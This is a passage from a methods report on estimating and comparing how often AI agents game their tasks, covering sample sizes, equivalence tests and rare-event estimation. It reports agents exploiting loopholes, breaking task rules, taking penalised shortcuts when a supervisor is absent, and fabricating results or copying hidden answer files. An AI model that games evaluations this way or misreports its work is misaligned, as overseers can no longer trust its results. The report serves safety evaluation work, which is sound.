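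The estimated ICC also depends on how many times each task was run. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, it fell from 0.65 with two trials per question to 0.56 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues describe this decline as regression to the mean, but most of it is a bias that a formula can remove. Even if every question had the same success rate, the observed fractions from two trials would differ by chance, and their estimator counts those differences as between-question variance. Wang's correction subtracts the expected contribution, σ_w²/T. It lowers the two-trial estimate from 0.65 to 0.57 on the easiest level and from 0.43 to 0.20 on the hardest (own arithmetic). The hardest level's corrected estimate is only slightly closer to its 64-trial value of 0.30, so two trials on 26 questions are too few for a reliable estimate even with the correction.

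Wang also proposes modeling the variation in success rates across questions as a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average success rate. Under this model, half of the variance lies within questions, so the ICC is 0.5 whatever the average. Even unlimited repeats of one question would then provide only as much information about the average as two independent answers. Wang found that the model fits success rates on several benchmarks well, but did not test it on gaming.

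### Recovering the ICC from repeated passes

A published mean and spread are sometimes enough for a rough estimate of the ICC. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold ten times over the same 500 tasks, it solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Since the tasks never changed, this spread comes only from within-task variation. One pass has a variance of σ_w²/500, so

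σ_w² = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125

The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257. About half of this is within-task variance, so the ICC is about 0.5 (own arithmetic), as in Wang's model.

This method is rough because it reduces 5,000 outcomes to ten totals. With ten passes, the 95% interval for the within-task share runs from about a quarter of the variance to all of it (own arithmetic). In Wang's example of 100 questions with five answers each, an estimate of prediction noise from the five total scores has about 500 times the variance of one from the individual questions.

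Two other figures from the same study provide a check on the ICC. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, these figures imply ICCs of about 0.62 and 0.56 respectively (own arithmetic). The true ICC is probably a little above 0.5.

The same calculation gives within-task shares from 0.18 to 0.93 across the study's 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, with a median of about 0.5. Estimates from ten passes would vary about this much even if the true share were 0.5 for every combination (own arithmetic).

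In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, there is no sign that temperature zero made agents' results on individual tasks more consistent. The estimated within-task share of variance was higher at temperature zero for all six pairs of model and scaffold, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.37 at the recommended temperatures (own arithmetic), though the uncertainty is too large to show a real increase. A lower temperature might have been expected to raise the ICC, as it does in Miller's example of true-or-false questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each rate becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions and leaves none within them. Lowering the temperature in that case doesn't reduce the overall noise, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it either.

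### Unstable tasks and unstable configurations

Counts for individual tasks show more than an ICC does. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding assignments and checked the results with tests and similar formal checks. The agent passed 15 assignments every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The full counts for each assignment give an ICC of about 0.37, so the 160 runs provide about as much evidence as 65 independent runs (our calculation).

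Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable assignments, but that set is half of the benchmark. It may be larger still, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing an assignment would pass all five runs 59% of the time. The 32 assignments are also not fully independent, because they are 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Clustering by scenario would therefore be safer and might give a smaller effective sample size.

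Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, divided the variance differently. They had agents find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. They tested 432 configurations, varying the instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and underlying model, and repeated each configuration five times per task. Variation between repeats of the same configuration made up about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and about 61% among all completed runs.

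These percentages are not estimates of 1 − ICC for a single agent, because the remaining variance includes the effects of deliberately changing the agent and so depends on how different the configurations are. If the configurations had differed only by small changes to the prompt, the share due to repetition would probably have been higher. The scores also exclude unfinished runs, which made up 38% of runs on the RNA task. The result does show that even large changes to an agent's set-up can be hard to detect with one run per configuration.

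The tasks also differed widely around these averages. When the task was to classify DNA sequences, only 0.5% of completed runs failed to make a genuine attempt, and repeats agreed closely. When it was to estimate galaxies' distances from images, 54% failed to do so, and repeats of the same configuration often disagreed. An ICC measured on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the ICC on another.

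### Concentration of gaming in particular tasks

All of these ICCs are for success or scores. There is reason to expect gaming to be more concentrated in particular tasks, since an agent can't game a task without a usable loophole. The Wordle experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* is an extreme case. Qwen3.6-plus gamed every run at the easiest hiding level and none at the five harder ones. If each level counts as a task, the ICC is 1, and the 180 runs (30 per level) provide only as much evidence as six runs, one per level.

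The repeats are still useful for measuring what the agent does at each level, which is the question here. The researchers chose the six levels deliberately, so an average over them has little meaning and nobody needs to treat them as a random sample. With the 30 runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the gaming rate at each harder level is less than 10% (own arithmetic).

In Prasad and colleagues' study of planted shortcuts, differences between the three task families alone account for about 35% of the total variance in gaming, pooled over agents (our calculation). Differences between tasks within the same family would add to that share.

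A larger test, described on the web page *reward hacking*, had about 80 models each answer 250 programming problems ten times. With an ICC of 0.5, the 2,500 answers from each model would be equivalent to about 455 independent answers (own arithmetic). The test's developers note that a small fraction of the problems are unsolvable. If a model gamed mainly those problems, the ICC would be higher and the effective sample size would be closer to 250. Publishing the number of gamed answers for each problem would show whether this happened.

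When gaming is rare, the estimated ICC depends on a handful of runs. Suppose an agent does three runs on each of 100 tasks and games three of the 300 runs. If all three gaming runs are on one task, the estimate is 1, and if they are on three different tasks, it is about 0. The first result is strong evidence of concentration, because three gaming runs scattered at random would land on the same task in only about two of every 100,000 studies. The second is much weaker evidence that gaming is evenly spread, because an agent with a 30% rate on each of those three tasks would game any given one exactly once in three runs 44% of the time (own arithmetic).

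### More tasks or more repeats?

For a fixed number of rollouts, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many tasks as possible and adding repeats only when the tasks run out. This follows from the variance formula. Fixing the total number of rollouts, nT, also fixes the within-task term, so only adding tasks can reduce the variance further.

In their example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and splitting 400 runs across 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than splitting them across ten. They call a ratio of five typical, but it corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.83, higher than any they measured. The advice to use more tasks with fewer runs each still holds at lower ICCs, since the reduction is 65% at an ICC of 0.5 and 61% at 0.3 (own arithmetic).

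The rule assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. For gaming, someone may have to design the task, plant a loophole and check that the detector works. If a new task costs c times as much as a single run, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

T = √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²) = √(c × (1 − ICC)/ICC)

If creating a task costs as much as 20 runs (c = 20), the best choice is four or five runs per task at an ICC of 0.5 and about two at an ICC of 0.8 (own arithmetic). When the tasks already exist, c is close to zero, so one run per task is best for estimating the average.

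But researchers can't estimate the ICC from one run per task, or distinguish the two agents at the start of this section. They can do both with few extra runs by running every task once and then repeating the tasks on which the agent gamed. With 1,000 tasks and ten gaming runs, rerunning those ten tasks ten times each adds only 100 runs. The agent with a 1% chance on every task would game in about one of those runs, and the agent that always games particular tasks would game in all 100. The researchers should still estimate the average rate from the first pass alone. If they pooled all 1,100 runs for the second agent, they would report a rate of 10% instead of 1% (own arithmetic), because they repeated only the tasks on which it had gamed.

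## How many rollouts show that two rates differ, or that one rate is stable?

Suppose retraining cuts an agent's gaming rate from 10% to 5%. If the developer tests each version with 100 rollouts, a standard test will detect the improvement only about 27% of the time. About one time in nine, the new version will game its task in at least as many rollouts as the old one (own arithmetic). Showing that a rate has not changed takes a different kind of test and often more rollouts.

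### Sample size for two rates

To compare two rates, researchers divide the observed difference by its standard error. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call the difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which means the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors.

The power of a study is its probability of finding a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, since the estimate will then exceed 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time. With n independent rollouts per agent, this requires

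n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

The table gives the number of rollouts needed per agent for 80% power at 5% significance (own calculations, rounded). The last two columns apply the design effect and assume that each agent gets its own random sample of tasks.

| Gaming rates | Independent rollouts | 5 runs per task, ICC 0.3 | 10 runs per task, ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
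| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 5,100 | 12,700 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 620 | 1,500 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 430 | 1,100 |

Detecting that one agent games its tasks twice as often as another takes about 20 gaming runs from the agent with the lower rate, whether that rate is 1% or 10%. Comparing rates takes more rollouts when gaming is rare, because collecting 20 gaming runs takes about 2,000 rollouts at a 1% rate and about 200 at 10%.

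Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so overlap is a poor test of whether they differ. If each rate has a standard error of one point, their 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 3.9 points apart, but the difference is significant at 2.8 points (own arithmetic).

### Fisher's exact test

The sample-size formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when there are only a few gaming runs. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by taking the total number of gaming runs as given and asking how they would fall between the two groups by chance. If k of the runs in two groups of n show gaming, the probability that exactly a of them are in the first group is

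P(a) = C(n, a) × C(n, k − a) / C(2n, k)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a runs from n. The p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The rules forbade training on a labelled evaluation file or computing features from the batch of flights being scored. With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent Hermes broke these rules in 5 of 52 runs and the agent pi in none of 52. If the two agents were equally likely to break the rules, Hermes would commit all five violations 2.8% of the time, and pi would do so equally often. The two-sided p-value is therefore 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A sixth violation by Hermes would have lowered it to 2.7% (own arithmetic). The 5.7% figure overstates the evidence, because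 these are the highest and lowest counts among six pairings of agent and model.

Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its actual false positive rate is usually below 5%. It needs about 10% more rollouts than the table shows. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes roughly 2,500 rollouts per agent, and distinguishing 5% from 10% takes roughly 470 (own arithmetic). The test also assumes that rollouts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not.

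### Paired comparisons on shared tasks

If both agents attempt the same tasks, a set with many easy loopholes raises both rates, and much of this effect cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. With n shared tasks and T runs of each per agent,

Variance of the difference = σ_d²/n + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/(nT)

Here σ_d² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' gaming rates, and σ_wA² and σ_wB² are their within-task variances. If both agents tend to game the same tasks, σ_d² is small.

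In the table, distinguishing a gaming rate of 5% from one of 10% takes 2,400 rollouts per agent, with ten runs per task and an ICC of 0.5. If both agents run the same tasks and their gaming rates correlate at 0.8 across tasks, about 730 are enough. If the claim covers only the tested tasks, σ_d² drops out and about 220 rollouts are enough, half the number needed with independent rollouts (own arithmetic).

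With one run per task, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which ignores every task on which the two agents had the same outcome. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to check whether compressing a model lowers its accuracy. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the number favouring one model follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.79 points below the original, but the disagreements favoured the original often enough to give a p-value below 0.00002.

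The same test works for gaming. Suppose one agent games 24 of 500 tasks and another games 12, with ten tasks gamed by both. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.06. McNemar's exact test uses the 14 tasks that only the first agent gamed and the two that only the second gamed, and gives 0.004 (own arithmetic). The lower p-value comes entirely from the overlap, so pairing would help very little if the two agents gamed unrelated tasks.

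Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping examples on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add nothing to the test. For gaming, that would mean dropping tasks without a usable loophole. Doing so raises both agents' measured gaming rates, so researchers should not present the rates from the reduced set as the agents' rates on the whole benchmark.

The exact test is also conservative when there are few disagreements. With fewer than six, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05, even if all of them point the same way. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If seven disagreements point one way and one points the other, the exact p-value is 0.07 and the mid-p value is 0.04 (own arithmetic). A difference that is significant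 on only one of these tests is weak evidence, and researchers should choose the test before they see the counts.

When each task is run several times, researchers can subtract one agent's gaming fraction from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. *FIRE* (2026), a study of ways to make agents more reliable, used two attempts per task in each condition. Its permutation test randomly flips the signs of the task differences and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. On 14 tasks, this gave a p-value of 0.061, while a bootstrap interval for the same effect excluded zero. *FIRE* reports both results, which is better than reporting only the more favourable one.

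Using pairing and repetition together makes smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example, two models score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points for significance, and a paired comparison needs about 8. Averaging many answers per problem reduces the paired gap to between 2 and 4 points. Gaming rates may not show the same gain, because Wang's data measure only whether answers are correct.

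### The power table for full benchmark runs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete passes through a benchmark each agent needs. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes and Δ is the difference to detect, then

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

When the spread is 1.5 points, the median in the experiments, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. When the spread is 0.7 points, the smallest observed, detecting a one-point difference takes 8 passes per agent.

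Each pass covers the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so 9 passes are 4,500 rollouts per agent and 36 passes are 18,000. Distinguishing success rates of 34% and 36% would take about 8,900 rollouts per agent under the formula for independent rollouts (own arithmetic). Bjarnason and colleagues need half as many because every pass uses the same tasks, and about half of the variance in their data comes from differences between tasks.

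Their table therefore leaves out variation from the choice of tasks. It can show whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it is better at repairing software in general. If half of each agent's variance lies between tasks and the agents' success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, nine passes would have only 39% power to detect a two-point difference in general performance. Unlimited passes would raise the power only to 56% (own arithmetic).

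The formula assumes that σ is already known, but a single pass gives no estimate of the spread between passes. The smallest entries in the table, one pass per agent, are therefore valid only if σ can be estimated from earlier runs or from results for individual tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which measures the side effects of agents' actions, has the opposite design. Each model attempted each of 201 tasks once at temperature zero. The tasks came from 47 templates, and the paper computed intervals by resampling whole templates. These intervals cover some of the variation between repeated runs as well as some from the choice of templates, although the paper describes them as covering only the choice of templates. If an agent's result on a task is partly luck, that luck adds to the observed differences between templates, which the intervals reflect.

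*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each. Intervals from resampling whole tasks were about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated all attempts as independent, which implies an ICC of about 0.3 (own arithmetic).

Comparisons with very few runs often pick the wrong winner. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared agents on the same model by the quality of the programs they delivered, not by how often they gamed the task. With three runs of each of two agents, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. The paper estimates that reliably detecting the largest gap between two agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

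### Why a non-significant difference does not show stability

The same study compared how often runs on GLM-5.3 and on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash failed to deliver a usable program that followed the rules. The larger model failed in 12 of 156 runs and the smaller in 6 of 156, and Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.22. The paper concludes only that this is too little evidence to call the larger model less reliable. The result doesn't show that the two are equally reliable either. If the true failure rates were exactly the observed ones, 7.7% and 3.8%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time, and finding one 80% of the time would take about 570 runs of each model (own arithmetic).

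A small enough study will almost never find a significant difference, so a nonsignificant result does not establish that a rate is stable. In an equivalence test, researchers must instead show that any difference is small. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then test, separately in each direction, whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. If both one-sided tests succeed at the 5% level, they can claim equivalence within the margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

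Four of the larger model's 12 failures were programs that could not be scored, so it broke the rules in 8 of 156 runs, compared with 6 of 156 for the smaller model. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 5.1. Because the interval extends just past five points, the two models would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin (own arithmetic).

It would be wrong to choose a margin of 5.2 points instead so that the result passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin taken from the data shows which differences the study can exclude, but not that the remaining differences are too small to matter. One of the paper's own results excluded only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

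A difference can also be both significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models in the test passed with a margin of ten points, but McNemar's test still found significant differences for four of them, none above 4.8 points. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but it would be useless for a gaming rate of 5%, because an increase to 15% would count as no change. For low rates, the margin should be small compared with the rate.

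### How many rollouts an equivalence test needs

If two batches have the same true rate p and the margin is m, 80% power takes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

independent rollouts per batch. For a rate of 5%, that is about 2,000 rollouts per batch with a margin of two points and 8,100 with a margin of one (own arithmetic).

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a similar formula for paired data, but with 0.842 in place of 1.282. The smaller value is right for a single one-sided test. In an equivalence test, when the true difference is zero, the estimate can fall outside the margin in either direction, so the smaller value gives only 60% power. In Singh's main example, two compressed versions of a model gave different results on 17.7% of school mathematics problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two percentage points would take 2,730 problems,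 but 80% power would take about 3,800 (own arithmetic).

As Singh points out, the number of rollouts needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If one batch has a gaming rate of 5% and the other 6%, showing that the rates are within two points of each other takes about 6,400 rollouts per batch instead of 2,000 (own arithmetic).

Two agents can also have equal rates but behave differently. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and benchmark. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An agent could likewise keep a gaming rate of 5% after an update but game different tasks. A team that has patched particular loopholes would need to know this, so it should report how many tasks changed in each direction along with the overall rates.

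### Extra variation between batches

With more than two batches, researchers can test whether the rates vary more than chance would predict. Suppose there are several batches of n independent rollouts, k_j is the number of gaming runs in batch j, and q is the overall gaming fraction. The chi-square statistic is

X² = Σ (k_j − nq)² / [nq(1 − q)]

If the true rate never changes, X² averages one less than the number of batches, and with five batches it exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time.

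Suppose five batches of 200 rollouts contain 6, 14, 9, 17 and 4 gaming runs. The overall rate is 5%, so chance alone would give the counts a standard deviation of about 3.1. The observed standard deviation is 5.4, X² is 12.4, and the p-value is 0.014. These counts probably did not come from independent sampling at a constant rate.

The beta-binomial model estimates how large the extra variation is. It gives each batch its own gaming rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so that the variance of a batch's count is

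nq(1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the design effect again, with batches in place of tasks. In the example, ρ is about 0.01, so the underlying rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Five batches give only a rough estimate of this variation.

A non-significant chi-square result does not prove that a rate is stable either. If the true rate varied between batches with a standard deviation of one percentage point around 5%, the test would detect that variation in five batches of 200 rollouts only about 15% of the time (own arithmetic).

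If every batch runs the same tasks once each, the differences between tasks cancel, and chance variation is smaller than the formula assumes. For five batches and an ICC of 0.5, X² would average about 2 instead of 4, so the test could easily miss real changes. If each batch instead runs its own small set of tasks many times, X² may be large only because some batches happened to include easier loopholes. When batches share tasks, researchers can shuffle the batch labels within each task thousands of times and compare the observed spread between batches with the shuffled spreads, which works for any ICC.

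### Five seeds of a gridworld task

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play simple grid games designed to test AI safety. In the Absent Supervisor game, a short path to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward leaves out the penalty if the supervisor is absent, while the hidden reward always deducts it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's mean hidden rewards for five random seeds were 11.55, 16.35, 13.80, 6.05 and 13.75. The best seed scored almost three times as much as the worst, which might suggest that the model's behaviour is unstable.

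Whether it does depends on how many episodes were averaged to get each mean. The paper describes "100 episodes from 5 random seeds", which could mean 20 episodes per seed or 100. It is almost certainly 20, because every seed's mean is a multiple of 0.05, as the mean of 20 whole-number scores must be. Means of 100 such scores usually wouldn't be multiples of 0.05.

Within each seed, the standard deviation of the hidden reward was between 11.9 and 16.7. The average within-seed variance is about 205, so the standard error of a mean over 20 episodes is √(205/20), or about 3.2 points. The five means have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Chance alone would produce a spread at least this large about one time in five, so the seeds may not differ at all. If each seed had 100 episodes, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the same five means would be strong evidence of a difference (own arithmetic).

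The paper gives the overall result as 12.30 ± 3.48, where 3.48 is the standard deviation of the five means, calculated with a divisor of five. The usual estimate divides by four and gives 3.9. The uncertainty of the overall mean is smaller, with a standard error of about 1.7 points (own arithmetic). Çağatan and Zhao remark on high variance across seeds for the same model in another game, Distributional Shift. There the expected spread is 10.5 points and the observed spread is 15.2; a spread of 15.2 or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time (own arithmetic).

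The results also allow a rough count of gaming episodes. In the Absent Supervisor game, the gap between observed and hidden reward is a multiple of 1.5 for every seed of all four models, as it would be if each hidden penalty were 30 points and rewards were averaged over 20 episodes. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the gaps would then mean 11, 9, 6, 14 and 5 unsupervised penalties, and the chi-square test across the five seeds gives a p-value of 0.03 (own arithmetic, assuming at most one penalty per episode).

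This is weak evidence of instability, though it seems to contradict the result for the mean rewards. The other three models show less variation than chance would give on average, and the p-value for all four together is 0.32 (own arithmetic). The counts also depend on how often the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao report that all the models preferred the short path with or without a supervisor, so a seed with more unsupervised episodes would show more gaming even if the model behaved the same way.

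### What a claim of stability must state

A claim that a gaming rate is stable needs a margin chosen before the data were collected, the number of batches, and the number of rollouts in each. Two batches can agree by luck even if the rate drifts from week to week, and five large batches spread over a month are much better evidence than five from one afternoon. If the claim is that all the batches agree within the margin, every pair has to pass the equivalence test, which means ten pairs for five batches.

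The claim must also state whether the batches used fresh tasks or the same ones, because only fresh tasks can show that the rate holds for other tasks of that kind. On deterministic software, repeated batches of the same tasks also need new seeds.

Finally, researchers need to report whether the served model changed between batches. *Identical Runs, Different Results* fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but the companies hosting the models could change the underlying build, load or routing at any time. The researchers ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so a change at the host could have contributed to the difference in scores. They considered this unlikely, partly because an earlier comparison with overlapping runs had found a similar gain. Alternating between the two models throughout the study would have been safer. A team that repeats one model's test over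 several months can't alternate, but if it has the weights, it can run a fixed copy alongside the hosted version. If only the hosted version's gaming rate changes, the cause is probably the service, not the tasks or the detector.

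## Can a rare gaming rate be estimated with fewer full runs?

Distinguishing a gaming rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent rollouts per agent. At the $5 to $50 per episode that Thaman reports for leading models, those rollouts would cost $11,500 to $115,000 per agent. Researchers can sometimes spend less by stopping early, restarting runs from intermediate points, or sampling from an altered model and correcting for the change. Early stopping saves runs in most studies. The other two methods have had mixed results on language models, and none of the tests described below measured gaming in long agent runs.

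### Stopping a test early

A team can show with 95% confidence that an agent's gaming rate is below 5% if it sees 59 rollouts in a row without gaming. If the agent games one of them, the team could continue to 93 rollouts and allow one gaming run in total, then to 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. Used alone, each of these tests would wrongly pass an agent with a 5% rate at most 5% of the time. But if the team moves on to the next test whenever the agent fails one, such an agent has five chances and will pass about 12% of the time (own arithmetic).

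The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run without this problem. It compares how well two chosen rates explain the results so far. For rates of 1% and 5%, with k gaming runs among n rollouts, the ratio is

R = (0.05/0.01)^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n − k)

Each gaming run multiplies R by 5, and each honest run multiplies it by about 0.96, so it takes about 39 honest runs to offset one gaming run. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the team stops and accepts the 5% rate when R reaches 19, or the 1% rate when R falls to 1/19. The team therefore accepts 1% if the first 72 runs are all honest, and 5% if a third gaming run occurs within the first 48 runs.

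A fixed-sample test needs 181 rollouts for similar error rates. The sequential test needs about 113 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%, although it runs past 181 in roughly one study in ten. If the true rate is 2.5%, it needs about 160 on average and is about equally likely to reach either conclusion (own arithmetic).

The test chooses between two rates and does not give a good estimate of the actual rate. If it stops because three of the first 20 rollouts contained gaming, the observed rate of 15% is probably too high, because a cluster of gaming triggered the stop. The calculation also assumes independent rollouts, so the team should draw tasks in random order. Starting with the tasks that have the easiest loopholes could end the test before it reaches the others.

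An anytime-valid interval contains the true rate at every point in the study with 95% probability, so a team can look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. One version averages the probability of the data over all possible rates and divides it by the probability under a particular rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio ever reaches 20 in at most 5% of studies, a result known as Ville's inequality. The interval therefore contains every p for which the ratio is still below 20. When all n rollouts are honest, the condition is

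1 / [(n + 1)(1 − p)^n] < 20

After 300 rollouts with no gaming, the upper limit is 2.9%, compared with 1.2% for the two-sided exact fixed-sample interval (own arithmetic). Giving low rates more weight in the average would narrow the interval when gaming is rare. Even so, a team that knows it will do exactly 300 rollouts should use the fixed-sample interval.

### Restarting runs from intermediate states

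When gaming requires several unlikely steps, most full runs give no information about the later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about estimating failure rates at late steps. Splitting creates more runs at the stages that few would otherwise reach. If every gaming run must pass through states A_1 to A_m in order, then

P(gaming) = P(A_1) × P(A_2 | A_1) × … × P(gaming | A_m)

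Researchers estimate each factor as the fraction of runs that reach the next stage, then multiply the fractions. Suppose the agent finds a hidden answer file in 20 of 200 runs. The researchers save the agent's context and environment at that point in each of the 20 runs, and start ten continuations from each saved state. The agent opens the file in 20 of these 200 continuations. The researchers start another 200 continuations from the points where it opened the file, and the agent copies the answer in 20 of them. The estimated gaming rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

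Splitting uses 600 runs and continuations, 400 of which start partway through the task. If all the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 37% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 7,400 full runs for the same precision, and 600 full runs would have a 55% chance of showing no gaming (own arithmetic).

But continuations from the same saved state share everything the agent has already written and seen. If their outcomes therefore have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 200 continuations from 20 states give only about as much information as 54 independent ones (own arithmetic). The problem is worst when all the continuations come from one state. Suppose that in one in ten of the runs that find the file, the agent has already decided to use it and always does, and in the other runs it never does. If only one run finds the file, either all of its continuations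 will show gaming or none will. The estimate for this stage will then be 100% or zero instead of the correct 10%, however many continuations are run.

A badly chosen intermediate state can also bias the estimate. For example, an agent that fabricates its results may never look for the answer file and so never reach the first stage. If half of all gaming happened this way, the estimate would approach half the true rate. Researchers can avoid this by also continuing some of the runs that did not reach the stage and weighting them to represent all such runs.

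### Tests of splitting on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the very small probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. When that probability is far below 1/n, ordinary sampling with n inputs almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true value is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

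Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to this problem using the model's internal activations. They tested tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on models with one, two and four layers. Earlier methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero for the rarest tokens. Another earlier method consistently overestimated the probabilities. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. The paper measured errors against probabilities estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many inputs (own arithmetic), so errors for the rarest tokens are hard to measure.

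In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested a version of splitting that keeps partial texts of every kind. At set points during generation, the method sorts the partial texts into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies, which share the group's original weight. If one of 100 partial texts is promising, for example, the method might replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002 instead of 0.01. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that show the behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped.

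The grouping still determines how much the estimates scatter. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from a given opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the text and a toxicity score later. With 14,336 samples per estimate, it was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the rate. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 was also uncertain, because it came from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million samples (own arithmetic).

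The method seems to help less with more common behaviour. Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For a request with a rate of 0.25%, the best grouping gave a spread of about 0.07 percentage points, versus 0.16 for ordinary sampling. For requests with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the spreads were 0.52 and 0.76 points, no better than the 0.50 and 0.60 expected from ordinary sampling (own arithmetic). With only five repetitions behind each spread, these results suggest that splitting may offer little benefit for gaming rates of a few percent.

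Good intermediate states may be harder to find in agent runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty partway through a long research task poorly predicted whether it would fail, partly because agents often changed direction. Grouping runs by that signal could therefore be little better than grouping them at random. When researchers know the loophole, an observable event, such as opening the grader's files, is probably a better choice. *SCARCE* (2026), which studies attempts to make models break their safety rules, instead learns the stages from data. Because it uses the same samples to set the stages and estimate their probabilities, it applies Ville's inequality to limit how far the running estimate can rise above the true value.

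### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then gives each run a weight to correct for the change:

Estimated rate = average of [P_original(run) / P_altered(run)] × gaming

where gaming is 1 if the run contains gaming and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 50 times as likely to produce a particular gaming run, that run counts as 1/50 of a gaming run.

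In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to models' internal activations. On five models and 313 harmful requests, they report matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This is the most promising result of its kind, but the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the method's accuracy for much rarer behaviour, though some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

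The method also fails if the altered model misses some of the ways the original model shows the behaviour. For example, an agent altered to look for answer files might rarely fabricate results, even if the original agent usually gamed its tasks by fabricating them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few runs of a missed kind then get enormous weights, which makes the estimate very unstable.

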